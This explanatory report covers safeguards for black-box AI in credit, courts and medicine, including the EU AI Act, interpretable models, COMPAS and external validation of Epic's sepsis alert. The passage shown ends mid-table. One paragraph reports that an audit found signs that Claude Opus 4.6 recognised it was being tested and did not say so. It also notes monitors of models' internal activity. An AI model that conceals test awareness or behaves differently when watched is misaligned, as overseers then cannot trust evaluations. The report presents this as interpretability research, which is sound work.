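# Guardrails for black-box AI in high-stakes settings: what experts propose and where they disagree

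## What makes an AI system a black box, and when the stakes are high

An AI system is usually called a black box when people cannot follow how it gets from input to output, because it is too complex, its owner keeps it secret, or both. Many organisations already rely on such systems for serious decisions. Hospitals use sepsis alerts to flag patients who may be developing a life-threatening reaction to infection, banks score loan applicants, and some American courts consult COMPAS, a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. A mistake can damage someone's health or livelihood or deprive them of their liberty, and the person harmed often has no way to find out what went wrong.

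Computer scientists, lawyers and regulators have proposed many guardrails, which are technical, organisational and legal measures to prevent such harm, catch it early or compensate for it. They disagree about which ones to require. Much of the disagreement is about how well someone must understand a system before a given guardrail can work, so it helps to begin with what people do and do not understand about these systems.

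### Written rules and trained parameters

In an ordinary program, a person writes the rules. A bank's programmer might write a rule that sends any applicant with two missed payments in the past year to a loan officer for review. Anyone who asks why an applicant was sent to review can find that rule and ask the bank to defend it.

Nobody writes the rule that a trained model follows. The developers choose a type of calculation with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and collect past cases, such as a few hundred thousand old loans with a record of whether each borrower repaid. The training software runs a case through the calculation, measures how far the answer was from what happened, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this until the errors stop shrinking. The bank ends up with a file of numbers that predicts repayment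 fairly well.

Training does not by itself make a black box. If the calculation is a plain weighted sum of five named inputs, a person can read the finished parameters: one of them might mean that each missed payment takes twelve points off the score. A model simple or structured enough for a person to follow in this way is an interpretable model. The difficulty comes with larger designs, above all neural networks, which Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, describes as an input layer and an output layer with one or more hidden layers between them. Each unit in a hidden layer typically computes something like

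h = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

where the x's are the numbers arriving from the layer before, the w's and b are parameters, and f is a simple fixed function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. Each step is elementary arithmetic, and anyone holding the file can reproduce it. But after the first hidden layer the x's no longer stand for income or missed payments. They are blends of blends. The training process corrected only the final answer, so nothing pushed the quantities in the middle towards anything a person has a word for. Researchers have learned to read parts of what goes on inside large networks, though a complete account of one is still out of reach.

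Müller argues that opacity matters even when the predictions are good, because a customer who asks why the bank refused a credit card wants a justification in terms of reasons, and a causal account is no substitute. The full list of the model's multiplications is a perfect causal account, but the customer can't learn from it whether the bank had a bad reason. For instance, the old loan records may have carried a bias against foreigners that the model now reproduces. Müller adds that people demand more justification as the stakes rise, most strictly in legal decisions and safety-critical work.

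One objection, which Müller acknowledges, is that humans are not very good at explaining themselves either. Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that people hold machines to a double standard. The point has some force, since an experienced radiologist may not be able to say how she spotted a tumour. But a lawyer can cross-examine her, and other radiologists won't necessarily share her blind spots, whereas if a thousand hospitals buy the same model, its blind spots affect them all.

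### Three sources of opacity

People who call a system a black box may be complaining about different things. In *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell traced opacity to secrecy, to readers' lack of technical training, and to complexity that even experts can't understand. The distinction matters because the remedies differ.

Some AI systems are opaque because their owners keep the workings secret. A company may be guarding its formula as a trade secret, or an agency may worry that people will game a score once they know how it works. Müller calls this "shallow opacity". In his example, a bank tells a customer that "the system has decided", although it could find the reasons if it wanted to. A court or legislature can remedy this by ordering the owner to open the system to a regulator, an auditor or the person affected.

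An AI system can be a black box to someone because they lack technical training. A judge who never learned to read code may understand the system no better after seeing its complete code, and publishing more code does not help her. She needs an expert she can trust or an explanation in plain language.

Opacity caused by complexity is the hard case, because neither a court order nor a course in statistics will remove it. Müller calls this standard opacity and stresses that it concerns what experts could find out through research as well as what they know today. A hospital or bank facing it can choose an interpretable model instead. It can ask for a post-hoc explanation, an account of the output that a second method produces afterwards and that may not match what the model computed. Or it can accept that it won't understand the model's inner workings and try to control the system by testing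 its behaviour beforehand and monitoring it in use.

All three obstacles can be present at once, and removing one tends to expose the next. Suppose a rejected applicant sues and the court orders the bank to hand over its model. The model is no longer secret, but her lawyer can't interpret the file of ten million numbers and hires a statistician. The statistician runs the model and reproduces the rejection exactly, but still can't say why it happened. A law that requires "transparency" without specifying which obstacle to remove may produce only the file. In *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025) make a related complaint about European law, which they find uses "transparency", "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeably.

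### When the stakes are high

A setting is high-stakes when an error can seriously harm someone's health, safety, liberty, livelihood or rights. People can disagree about borderline cases, so legislators who want to attach duties to such settings need a more precise definition. The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 addresses this by creating a legal class of "high-risk" systems. The class is meant to be limited because the European Commission believes most AI systems pose little or no risk.

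The European Commission's *Article 6* page reproduces the classification rule, which sets out two routes by which an AI system can count as high-risk. One covers AI that is itself a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if product law already requires an outside body to assess that product before sale. *High-risk AI systems*, a summary by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, gives the EU's rules on medical devices and toys as examples of such product laws. A sepsis alert would probably count as high-risk under this route.

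The other route is a list of uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and courts and elections. *Annex III*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers credit scores, the ranking of emergency patients, the filtering of job applications, the marking of students' work, police assessments of whether someone will reoffend, and tools that help a judge apply the law to the facts. Some of its boundaries are odd. It includes pricing for life and health insurance but not for car insurance. It also includes credit scoring but exempts the detection of financial fraud, although a customer whose account the bank freezes by mistake may be worse off than one who fails to get a card.

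A developer can also argue that a listed system falls outside the class because it poses no significant risk, for example if it only performs a narrow procedural task or polishes work that a person has already finished. The developer makes this judgement itself, documents it and registers the system. The exemption never covers profiling, the automated evaluation of things such as a person's finances, health or behaviour, so an ordinary credit score does not qualify.

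The duties fall on two kinds of organisation. The developer builds the system, or has it built, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. Its legal term is "provider", defined on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. The deployer, such as a hospital, bank or court, uses the system under its own authority. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a deployer can take on a developer's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A hospital that used a general office chatbot to rank emergency patients would seem to meet the last condition. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

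None of the high-risk duties applies yet. They were due on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and 2 August 2027 for the product route. Days before the first date, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The legislators attributed the postponement to delays in producing the technical standards developers would use to show compliance and in setting up the national authorities that would check it. They also moved machinery from the Act's main regime to the EU's separate machinery law, which the Commission must now amend to match.

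A transitional rule exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Further units of the same type and model are also exempt. A private bank could therefore buy a credit-scoring system in November 2027 and run it for years without those duties applying, as long as the developer does not significantly change the design. For systems meant for public authorities, developers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

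Neither route depends on how opaque the model is. The European Union's legislators instead treat opacity as a reason for the duties, listing a lack of transparency among the risks inherent to AI, alongside bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy or robustness, and vulnerability to attack. The classification depends on the system's intended purpose, as the developer describes it in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Classifying by purpose works well for a system with one purpose.

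### Narrow and general-purpose systems

A narrow prediction model predicts one thing. A sepsis alert, for example, uses vital signs and laboratory results to estimate a patient's risk of sepsis, and the hospital can later compare that estimate with what happened to the patient. The developer may be unable to explain why the model is right, but everyone knows what it is for and therefore roughly what a failure would look like.

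A general-purpose model, such as the ones behind today's chatbots, can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", in the words of the European Commission's text of the Act. Developers typically train it first to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, and then to be useful. It learns to do much that nobody specified, such as translating a contract or suggesting a diagnosis, so developers have to test it to find out what it can do. They test extensively before release, but they can only try what occurs to them, and users go on discovering abilities and failures later. While the main unknown with a narrow model is why it gives a particular answer, developers of a general-purpose model also don't fully know what it can do.

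This second gap fits what Müller calls deep opacity, where analysts "cannot possibly know what the system might do", however carefully its makers built it. He developed the term for privacy and large-scale data analysis. Whether general-purpose models are so permanently opaque is debatable, since testing keeps revealing information about them. When a model is released, though, its developer's knowledge of it is incomplete, and the deployer usually knows even less.

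General-purpose AI fits poorly with rules built around a purpose. The EU AI Act defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, which gives a sepsis alert a clear target and a chatbot hardly any. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, if a developer presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as part of its purpose and the whole system is classified as high-risk. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the developer's advertising suggests otherwise. This seems a sensible way to assign responsibility, but how the system behaves in all those uses remains unknown.

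### The safeguards and the question that divides them

The proposals fall into eight broad families, and most serious schemes combine several.

- **Restriction** keeps opaque models out of certain uses, or admits them only where no interpretable model does the job as well.
- **Testing** measures a system's performance before anyone relies on it.
- **Audit** brings in someone other than the team that built the system to examine it, or its developer, against stated criteria.
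- **Disclosure** obliges developers and deployers to give information to regulators, users or the people affected.
- **Human oversight** gives a named person the job of questioning the output and the power to overrule it.
- **Monitoring** continues the checking while the system is in use, so that the deployer can withdraw it if it goes wrong.
- **Liability** makes somebody pay for harm after the fact.
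- **Licensing** requires official permission before anyone develops or uses a system.

Liability rules and licensing require very different amounts of prior knowledge. A legislature can decide who pays for an injury without knowing much about the model that contributed to it, although the injured person may still struggle to prove the connection. A licensing authority has to know which abilities would justify refusing a license and which test would reveal them. Somebody can draw up that list for a credit-scoring system, but nobody has a complete list for a new general-purpose model.

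In their 2024 essay on American proposals, *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues distinguish two ways a requirement can fail. A requirement may be technically infeasible because the method it depends on does not exist or experts cannot agree on one. Their example is a rule that every AI system must explain its predictions, which existing methods struggled to do for the most advanced systems. A requirement may also be institutionally infeasible because no public body has the staff and expertise to enforce it. They conclude that governments should be wary of heavy general regulation and should first fill the gaps in what they know, for instance by requiring reports of harmful incidents.

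Supporters of licensing also start from how little is known about what a system can do, but they conclude that its developer should have to satisfy an authority before releasing it to the public. They argue that incident reports come only after something has gone wrong, and they fear harm that no later rule can undo. Opponents worry that the rules would miss the danger and burden everyone else. The two sides disagree about how much a government can reasonably require of developers and deployers while a system's abilities are still poorly understood.

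## Deciding whether an opaque model may be used at all

A hospital or court that is offered a black-box model must decide, before anyone tests or audits it, whether to accept an opaque model for that job at all. Some experts would refuse whenever a model people can understand does the job equally well. Their critics reply that people have always relied on doctors and medicines they could not fully explain. These critics think the buyer should ask whether someone can check the model's outputs and withdraw it if it fails.

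### The trouble with explaining a black box afterwards

The best-known argument for refusing to use opaque models comes from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She objects to building an opaque model and then attaching a post-hoc explanation, usually a simpler model that imitates the black box's outputs. If the simple model matched the black box in every case, nobody would need the black box. So the simple model must differ from it in some cases, and the user doesn't know which. If the two agree 90% of the time, a judge can't tell whether the defendant in front of her belongs to the other 10%.

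Even if an explanatory model matched every output of the original, it might calculate them differently. Suppose a recidivism model uses age and criminal history but not race. In the data Rudin has worked with, both are correlated with race, so a second model could reproduce most of the predictions from race and give that as the reason. It would fairly summarise who gets high scores but misdescribe how the first model calculates them. She thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake in 2016, when it fitted a model that included race to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. ProPublica's other main finding was that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated black people as high-risk far more often than white people. Rudin's objection doesn't apply to that finding, because counting errors doesn't require an explanation of the model.

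For images, the usual explanation is a saliency map, which highlights the parts of a picture that most affected the output. Rudin shows that, for a photograph of a husky, the map for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". A saliency map can show which part of the image mattered, but not what the network did with it. A sales demonstration that includes only the map for the correct answer will hide this limitation.

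Explanation tools can still be useful to engineers. Zech and colleagues noticed in 2018 that their network for reading chest X-rays was relying on the word "portable" in some images, which indicated the type of X-ray machine, not the condition of the patient's lungs. Rudin accepts that even a post-hoc explanation would have exposed that. A rough explanation is good enough for finding a bug because the engineer can confirm the suspicion by other means, but a patient or defendant who is given one as the reason for a decision usually has no way to check it.

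### A model that a person can read

Rudin's alternative is to build a model that needs no separate explanation. A common form is the points score. Doctors have devised hundreds of them by hand, and criminologists have used them since the 1920s. Software can now choose the features and the points from data. Here is an invented score for the risk that someone leaving prison will be arrested again:

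| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Under 25 at release | +2 |
| Each prior offence, up to four | +1 |
| 40 or older at release | −2 |
| Had a job before going to prison | −1 |

A fixed formula turns the total into a probability:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(total − 3))

A total of 3 points means a 50% risk, and a total of 4 means 73%. Suppose a man of 22 has two prior offences and is recorded as having no job. He gets 2 points for his age and 2 for his record, for a total of 4. If he did have a job, his total should have been 3. He can find the mistake on the sheet and show the parole board that it added 23 percentage points to his estimated risk. He can also object that employment shouldn't count at all.

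Another readable form is a short list of rules. Rudin gives one that a program called CORELS derived from records in Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. The program searches for the list that minimises

share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

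where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, a rule earns its place only by cutting the error rate by at least one percentage point. The number of possible lists is enormous, but the program found the best one for the Florida data in under a minute.

The list predicts that our 22-year-old will be arrested, but it would predict the opposite if he were 24 with the same record. That is a strange cutoff, and being able to read a model doesn't make it fair or sensible. It does let his lawyer see the cutoff and challenge it, whereas a black box may have equally strange cutoffs that nobody has found.

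### COMPAS in court

A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to prison after seeing his COMPAS risk scores. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the scores because their formula was a trade secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges continue to consider COMPAS, with what *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) summarises as "limitations and cautions". Judges may not treat the score as decisive, and the report that contains it must warn them that the vendor does not disclose how it is calculated. Judges who read the warning still have no way to learn the method from it.

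A New York parole board turned down Glenn Rodríguez, who had a nearly spotless record of rehabilitation but a high COMPAS score. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler wrote in the *New York Times* in 2017 that he found someone had entered a wrong answer on his COMPAS questionnaire. He couldn't show the board what difference the error made because he didn't know how much weight the formula gave to that answer.

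Such errors are probably common. COMPAS uses more than 130 inputs, and Rudin asks what happens if people enter 1% of them wrong. If the mistakes are independent, about 73% of forms with 130 inputs would contain at least one error (1 − 0.99^130). With three inputs, about 3% of forms would.

COMPAS's complexity seems to add very little accuracy. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared it with a model that used only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions. On the Broward County data, COMPAS was no more accurate than that model or the pooled guesses of people with no training in criminal justice. Rudin reports that the three-rule list is about as accurate too. All of them were right about two-thirds of the time, so a court that replaced COMPAS with a readable model would know why it made mistakes but would still make about as many.

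COMPAS is an awkward example for the wider debate because its opacity comes from secrecy. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin says its documentation suggests that people could understand the model if the vendor published it. They would then see, for example, that the score ignores how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed to account for that themselves, but she suspects many don't know this. The case against COMPAS is strong because a court order could have ended the secrecy, but it doesn't help a hospital decide what to do about a neural network that is too complex to understand.

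### Whether readable models are less accurate

Rudin argues that, contrary to common belief, a model can be accurate without being complicated, at least on structured data, meaning tables with meaningful columns such as age, income or blood pressure. When she and her colleagues tried to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms they compared on a fixed data set differed in performance by at most 1%. They gained much more by reading the models to find errors in the data and then correcting them.

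Rudin's most persuasive evidence is a contest that the credit-scoring company FICO ran in 2018. The organisers did not expect a readable model to be competitive, so they asked entrants to build a black box that predicted credit default and then explain it. A team that included Rudin instead entered a readable model, which added up separate contributions from each part of an applicant's record. It won a prize, and on that data the readable models performed as well as the black boxes.

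She also offers a reason to expect this elsewhere. Many different models often fit a finite set of records almost equally well, and she calls these models the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a readable model. This argument is plausible but isn't a proof, and it doesn't provide a way to find that model. Finding it can take heavy computation and a specialist who knows the field, and many organisations have nobody who can do the work. Vendors also have little reason to try, because a hospital won't pay per prediction for a rule short enough to fit on an index card.

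Rudin suggests a mandate that would bar black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model exists that performs equally well. She concedes that applying the mandate too broadly could drive companies out of areas where machine learning would do some good. Her weaker proposal would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task.

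To enact the mandate, legislators would have to define "the same level" of accuracy. If two models are each right about two thirds of the time on a test of 1,000 cases, each figure has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so a vendor could present a lucky two-point lead as proof that its black box is necessary. The law would have to set a tolerance in advance and specify who builds the rival model, because a vendor won't try very hard to build its own competitor. The reporting duty seems like a better place to start. It takes some of a statistician's time, and it would produce the comparisons that a regulator needs to enforce anything stricter.

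Images and language are harder for Rudin's side. She accepts that neural networks brought large gains in accuracy on images, and a points score for pixels would be meaningless. Her colleagues responded with a network that compares parts of a new picture with parts of its training pictures. It labels a bird a clay-coloured sparrow, for example, because the head and throat resemble those of known sparrows. These networks were about as accurate as the black boxes they were based on, but they are only partly readable. A person can see which patches the network matched, but the network learned its measure of similarity in training, and that measure may rest on features no birdwatcher would recognise.

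A recent test of an interpretable language model was discouraging. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave two language models of similar size the same 400 medical cases, half written by a physician and half real messages from patients. Doctors had judged that 144 of the cases contained a hazard, such as a dangerous drug interaction. Steerling-8B, which was designed for interpretability and routes its calculations through 33,732 named concepts that a person can inspect and change, flagged 51 of the hazards. Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary general-purpose model, flagged 65. When the researchers improved the program that sorted the written answers into "hazard" and "no hazard", Steerling's total rose to 62 and Qwen's to 105.

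The two models differ in many other ways, so the result doesn't show how much performance a model loses by being interpretable. It is more worrying that Steerling's named concepts had little to do with its answers. Nearly all of them stayed close to zero. Basu and colleagues adjusted the concepts related to a hazard to try to correct missed cases. This fixed 17 of the 85 missed cases but spoiled 25 of the 47 that the model had got right, which was no better than adjusting concepts at random. Buyers of a model advertised as interpretable should ask whether changing the readable part changes the output in the way its labels imply.

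### The case for checking outputs instead

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medical AI should be accepted on evidence that it works, even if nobody can explain how, and that demanding an explanation could deprive patients of the more accurate tool. Medicine has long relied on treatments that nobody could explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it reduces pain and inflammation, and they gave lithium to patients with bipolar disorder because evidence showed that it worked.

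The comparison is partly right, because trials can establish that something works without establishing why. But an aspirin tablet is the same in every hospital, whereas a model that did well in one hospital may do badly in another with different patients or X-ray machines. A model therefore needs checking in more places and for longer than a drug does.

In *Beyond Explainability*, the lawyers Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025) take a similar position. They sort systems by whether their outputs are valid, meaning reliable and consistent under testing, and by whether anyone can explain them. They would allow a valid but opaque system in a high-stakes setting, with safeguards, but not an explainable system that hasn't yet been validated. They are surely right to exclude the second, since a clear explanation of a wrong diagnosis helps nobody. They are less convincing when they suggest that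 systems both valid and explainable are often limited to simple models or low-stakes uses. Credit scoring is a high-stakes use, and FICO's contest is evidence against their claim. They add that validation must not become an excuse for opacity where explanation is practical.

Konrad and colleagues give the most developed version of this argument. They agree that evidence about a model's inner workings is useful, but they call it the "open-box fallacy" to claim that this evidence should decide whether anyone may deploy the model. They compare the decision to letting a surgeon operate. A hospital relies on a surgeon's training and exams, watches her results, and can take away her right to practise, all without asking for a theory of how her brain works.

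They would also authorise a model only for a particular use, because its competence can drop sharply between similar tasks. In a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues that they cite, AI helped management consultants with many tasks, but those who used it on one complex problem were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct answer.

To win authorisation, a use must have six properties. Konrad and colleagues rate the existing arrangements in several fields against them, including these two:

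| Property | What it requires | Medicine | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Actual use stays within the approved purpose | High | Medium |
| Independent checks | Someone can verify the outputs | High | Low |
| Monitoring | Someone would notice failures after release | Low | Low |
| Accountability | A named party is responsible | High | High |
| Contestability | People affected can get reasons and appeal | Medium | Low |
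| Revocation | Set triggers exist for withdrawing the system | Medium | Low |

The ratings are the authors' own illustration and not a measurement. They combine the six properties, which they call Verification Coverage, with a rule that the weakest one decides. Each property counts as 1 if it is present and properly documented and 0 if it isn't, and the result is the lowest of the six:

VC = min(v₁, v₂, …, v₆)

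A sepsis alert with five of the six properties has an average of 0.83 but a VC of 0, so the hospital isn't allowed to use it. One property can't make up for another. Even an excellent trial doesn't help patients if nobody notices that the alert has since stopped working. If the VC is 1, the institution in charge may consider the system but can still refuse it.

The lowest rating for both medicine and criminal justice is "low", so the rule gives them the same result, even though medicine falls short only on monitoring and criminal justice falls short on four properties. Medicine's monitoring is rated low because few AI devices come with a planned study of how they perform after release. Konrad and colleagues also rate credit, employment, and autonomous systems such as driverless cars, and each has at least one "low". A regulator who read the table as a list of permissions would therefore have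 to stop the use of opaque models in all five fields.

It makes more sense as a list of things to fix. The ratings describe whole fields, while the rule applies to one use in one place. A hospital can fix medicine's weak point for its own sepsis alert by setting up its own monitoring. No court can do as much for a secret risk score, because that would require someone able to verify the predictions, a real way for defendants to challenge them, and a standing decision about when to stop using the score.

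Rudin's objection also applies to the proposal's call for contestability, because any reasons people get from an opaque model have to be produced after the fact. Konrad and colleagues point to the notices that American lenders must give rejected applicants and to counterfactual explanations, which describe a small change that would have reversed the decision, such as having $1,000 less debt. A counterfactual is more trustworthy than most post-hoc explanations because the bank can check it by rerunning the model. But the applicant learns only that less debt would have helped. She doesn't learn whether there was a good reason for her debt to count as it did, which is the justification Müller's credit-card customer was asking for.

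### How far researchers can see into large models

Most of this dispute would disappear if researchers could read a large neural network as easily as a points score. Konrad and colleagues doubt that reading a model's internals would help enough. They cite a 53-point gap, reported by Basu and colleagues, between the information about hazards inside a model and what the model wrote in its answers.

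The figure of 53 is the rounded difference between two results from the test of Qwen on the 400 medical cases. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal numbers as input, to separate hazardous cases from harmless ones. Its AUROC was 98.2%, which means that it ranks a randomly chosen hazardous case above a randomly chosen harmless one 98.2% of the time. Qwen's written answers flagged 45.1% of the hazards.

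These are two different measures, though, so the difference has no clear meaning. With the improved sorting program, Qwen's answers flagged 72.9% of the hazards and the gap shrank to 25 points. The design may also have inflated the probe's score. The physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A classifier that could only tell a doctor's writing from a patient's would have an AUROC of about 83%, even if it could not recognize hazards. The finding also covers only one small general-purpose model, which was not built for clinical use.

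The attempts at repair are better evidence. Basu and colleagues identified 3,695 internal features associated with hazards and amplified the 20 strongest, but this changed none of the answers. Their best method, which shifted the model's internal values strongly in the direction typical of correct answers, fixed 19 of 79 missed hazards and spoiled 4 of 65 correct answers. So finding relevant information inside a model does not mean anyone can make the model use it. The researchers suggest using the probe as a separate alarm that sends doubtful cases to a person. That seems a sensible use of partial understanding, because the hospital can test an alarm like any other classifier.

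Tools for larger models have improved quickly. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe a snapshot of its internal activity in words and another copy to rebuild the snapshot from that description. The more accurate the rebuild, the more information the description must contain. During an audit of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method found signs that the model recognized it was being tested but did not mention this in its text. The researchers needed to confirm their findings by other means, and did, because the training rewards accurate rebuilding and does not directly reward faithful or readable descriptions, so Rudin's worry about explanations still applies.

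Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full account of how neural networks work. On 3 December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced that the team now concentrates on safety work likely to be useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down, so reading their written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Another is that AI systems have misbehaved in the real world and someone has to find out why. The team already runs monitors based on tools that put a model's internal activity into words, but doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Google DeepMind's team had turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, according to Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

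Some researchers remain optimistic about understanding neural networks. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. He estimates that about 90% of the neuron directions in one mid-sized language model have a single main function. He also found that when an old image network was given ordinary design improvements to help it learn, nearly every neuron in its last layer became easy to interpret, which hints that accuracy and interpretability can improve together. He offers this as a working hypothesis. In a more practical test, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that individual neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained for the purpose.

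Even if Cammarata is right, knowing what most neurons do is far from enough to explain how billions of parameters produced one answer about one patient. A hospital choosing a system today should treat a large model as opaque, regardless of what its developer can see inside it.

### Which uses suit which rule

Rudin's rule fits decisions about people that rest on structured records, such as credit, bail and parole. Readable models tend to do well on that kind of data, and the person affected has a strong claim to a reason they can dispute. Checking outputs also works worst for these decisions, because a bank never finds out whether rejected applicants would have repaid, and a court can't observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. A model can be wrong about these people for years without the error appearing in any accuracy figure. Anyone who wants to use an opaque model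 for such a decision should have to show that it has a real advantage over a well-built readable one.

Konrad and colleagues make the stronger argument about medical images. Readable models perform worse on them, a radiologist can look at the same scan, and a biopsy or later scan often shows whether the model or the radiologist was right. If an opaque model finds more tumours in a proper trial at the hospital that will use it, refusing it because nobody can trace the calculation would lead to avoidable deaths. The hospital would still need all six properties, and monitoring is the one it is most likely to lack.

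A sepsis alert falls between them. Its inputs are structured data, which favours a readable model, but the hospital learns within days whether a prediction was right, which makes an opaque model easier to check. It makes sense to build a good points score first and then test whether the black box catches enough additional cases among the hospital's own patients to justify the extra monitoring. Rudin's mandate would allow the black box in that case, since it forbids one only when a readable model performs equally well.

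A buyer considering a general-purpose model can first ask whether the job needs one. An emergency department that wants to rank patients may do better with a points score than a chatbot. Drafting discharge letters does need a language model, and a doctor can compare each draft with the patient's notes before signing it. If nobody has a workable way to check the outputs, Konrad and colleagues would not let the system act on its own in decisions with serious consequences. It could still advise a named person who answers for the result.

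## Testing a system before it is used

A hospital willing to accept an opaque model on evidence that it works can get that evidence from the usual tests, which come in stages, each more expensive than the one before. The developer first tests the model on past cases kept out of training, and then somebody tries it on another hospital's records. Next, a hospital runs it on current patients without showing anyone the model's scores. After that, the hospital can compare patients whose doctors see the scores with patients whose doctors don't. At some point, people should also try to make the model fail. The developer, the hospital or an outside auditor can run most of these tests, and none of them requires knowing how the model works inside. However, the tested cases must resemble the ones the model will be used on later, and often they don't.

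### Past cases kept out of training

A developer typically sets aside part of its past cases, perhaps a fifth, trains the model on the rest and counts its errors on the cases set aside. This exposes a model that has memorised its training cases without learning patterns that apply to new ones. The test takes almost no extra work, so a vendor who can't produce an error figure from one isn't worth considering.

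Testing on held-out cases can't expose an error that runs through all the records. The best-known example is the sepsis alert that Epic Systems, a large American hospital software company, released in 2018. The alert gives each patient a new score every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect ranking. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers who later checked the alert, on two weaknesses in how Epic built it. Epic counted a case as sepsis if the hospital billed it as sepsis, and it dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics.

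The model also used antibiotics as an input. A doctor might suspect sepsis and order antibiotics, the order would raise the model's score, and the bill would later confirm the diagnosis. The model would then appear to predict sepsis on held-out records, because the same ordering and billing habits produced every record. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model did no better than chance when researchers gave it only the data from before a patient's treatment or tests.

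Developers can also make a held-out set less reliable by using it too often. Suppose a team tests 20 versions of a model on the same 1,000 cases, and each version's true accuracy is 80%. By luck alone, the best of the 20 will typically score about 82%, and the team will advertise that version.

### Records from another hospital

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's alert on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's health system. The alert's AUROC was 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the hospitalisations. The alert fired in 18% of them but missed 67% of the sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. The counts imply a specificity of 83%, meaning the alert did not fire in 83% of the hospitalisations without sepsis.

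Those figures sound mediocre but usable until someone works out how often an alert was right. For 1,000 hospitalisations, they give:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 23 | 47 | 70 |
| No sepsis | 158 | 772 | 930 |
| Total | 181 | 819 | 1,000 |

The share of alerts that are right, known as the positive predictive value, is therefore

23 / (23 + 158) ≈ 0.13

or about one in eight. The false alarms swamp the true ones because patients without sepsis outnumber the others by 13 to one. On a ward where 30% of patients develop sepsis, an alert with the same sensitivity and specificity would be right about 45% of the time. A buyer who sees only an AUROC can't work out either number.

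The count of 23 correct alerts overstates how much the system helped, because doctors had often already acted. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the alert identified only 183 who had not received antibiotics in time.

Epic disputed the findings and said that a higher alert threshold would reduce false positives, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would do that, but an alert that fires less often can't catch more cases, and this one was already missing two-thirds of them. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides had defined sepsis and its timing differently. That seems right, and it is a useful warning to buyers, because a competently run test can still measure something the hospital doesn't care about.

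A different hospital can also have different patients. Experts call this distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system was trained or tested on and those it is used on. The effect can be large. In studies at different hospitals, the first Epic model's AUROC has ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, which matches Epic's best claim. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reports that in two county emergency departments the model caught 14.7% of sepsis cases, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

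Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different kind of model, and each hospital can retrain it on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems, all of which had retrained it first. It beat the old version at every one. It also behaved quite differently from place to place:

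| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
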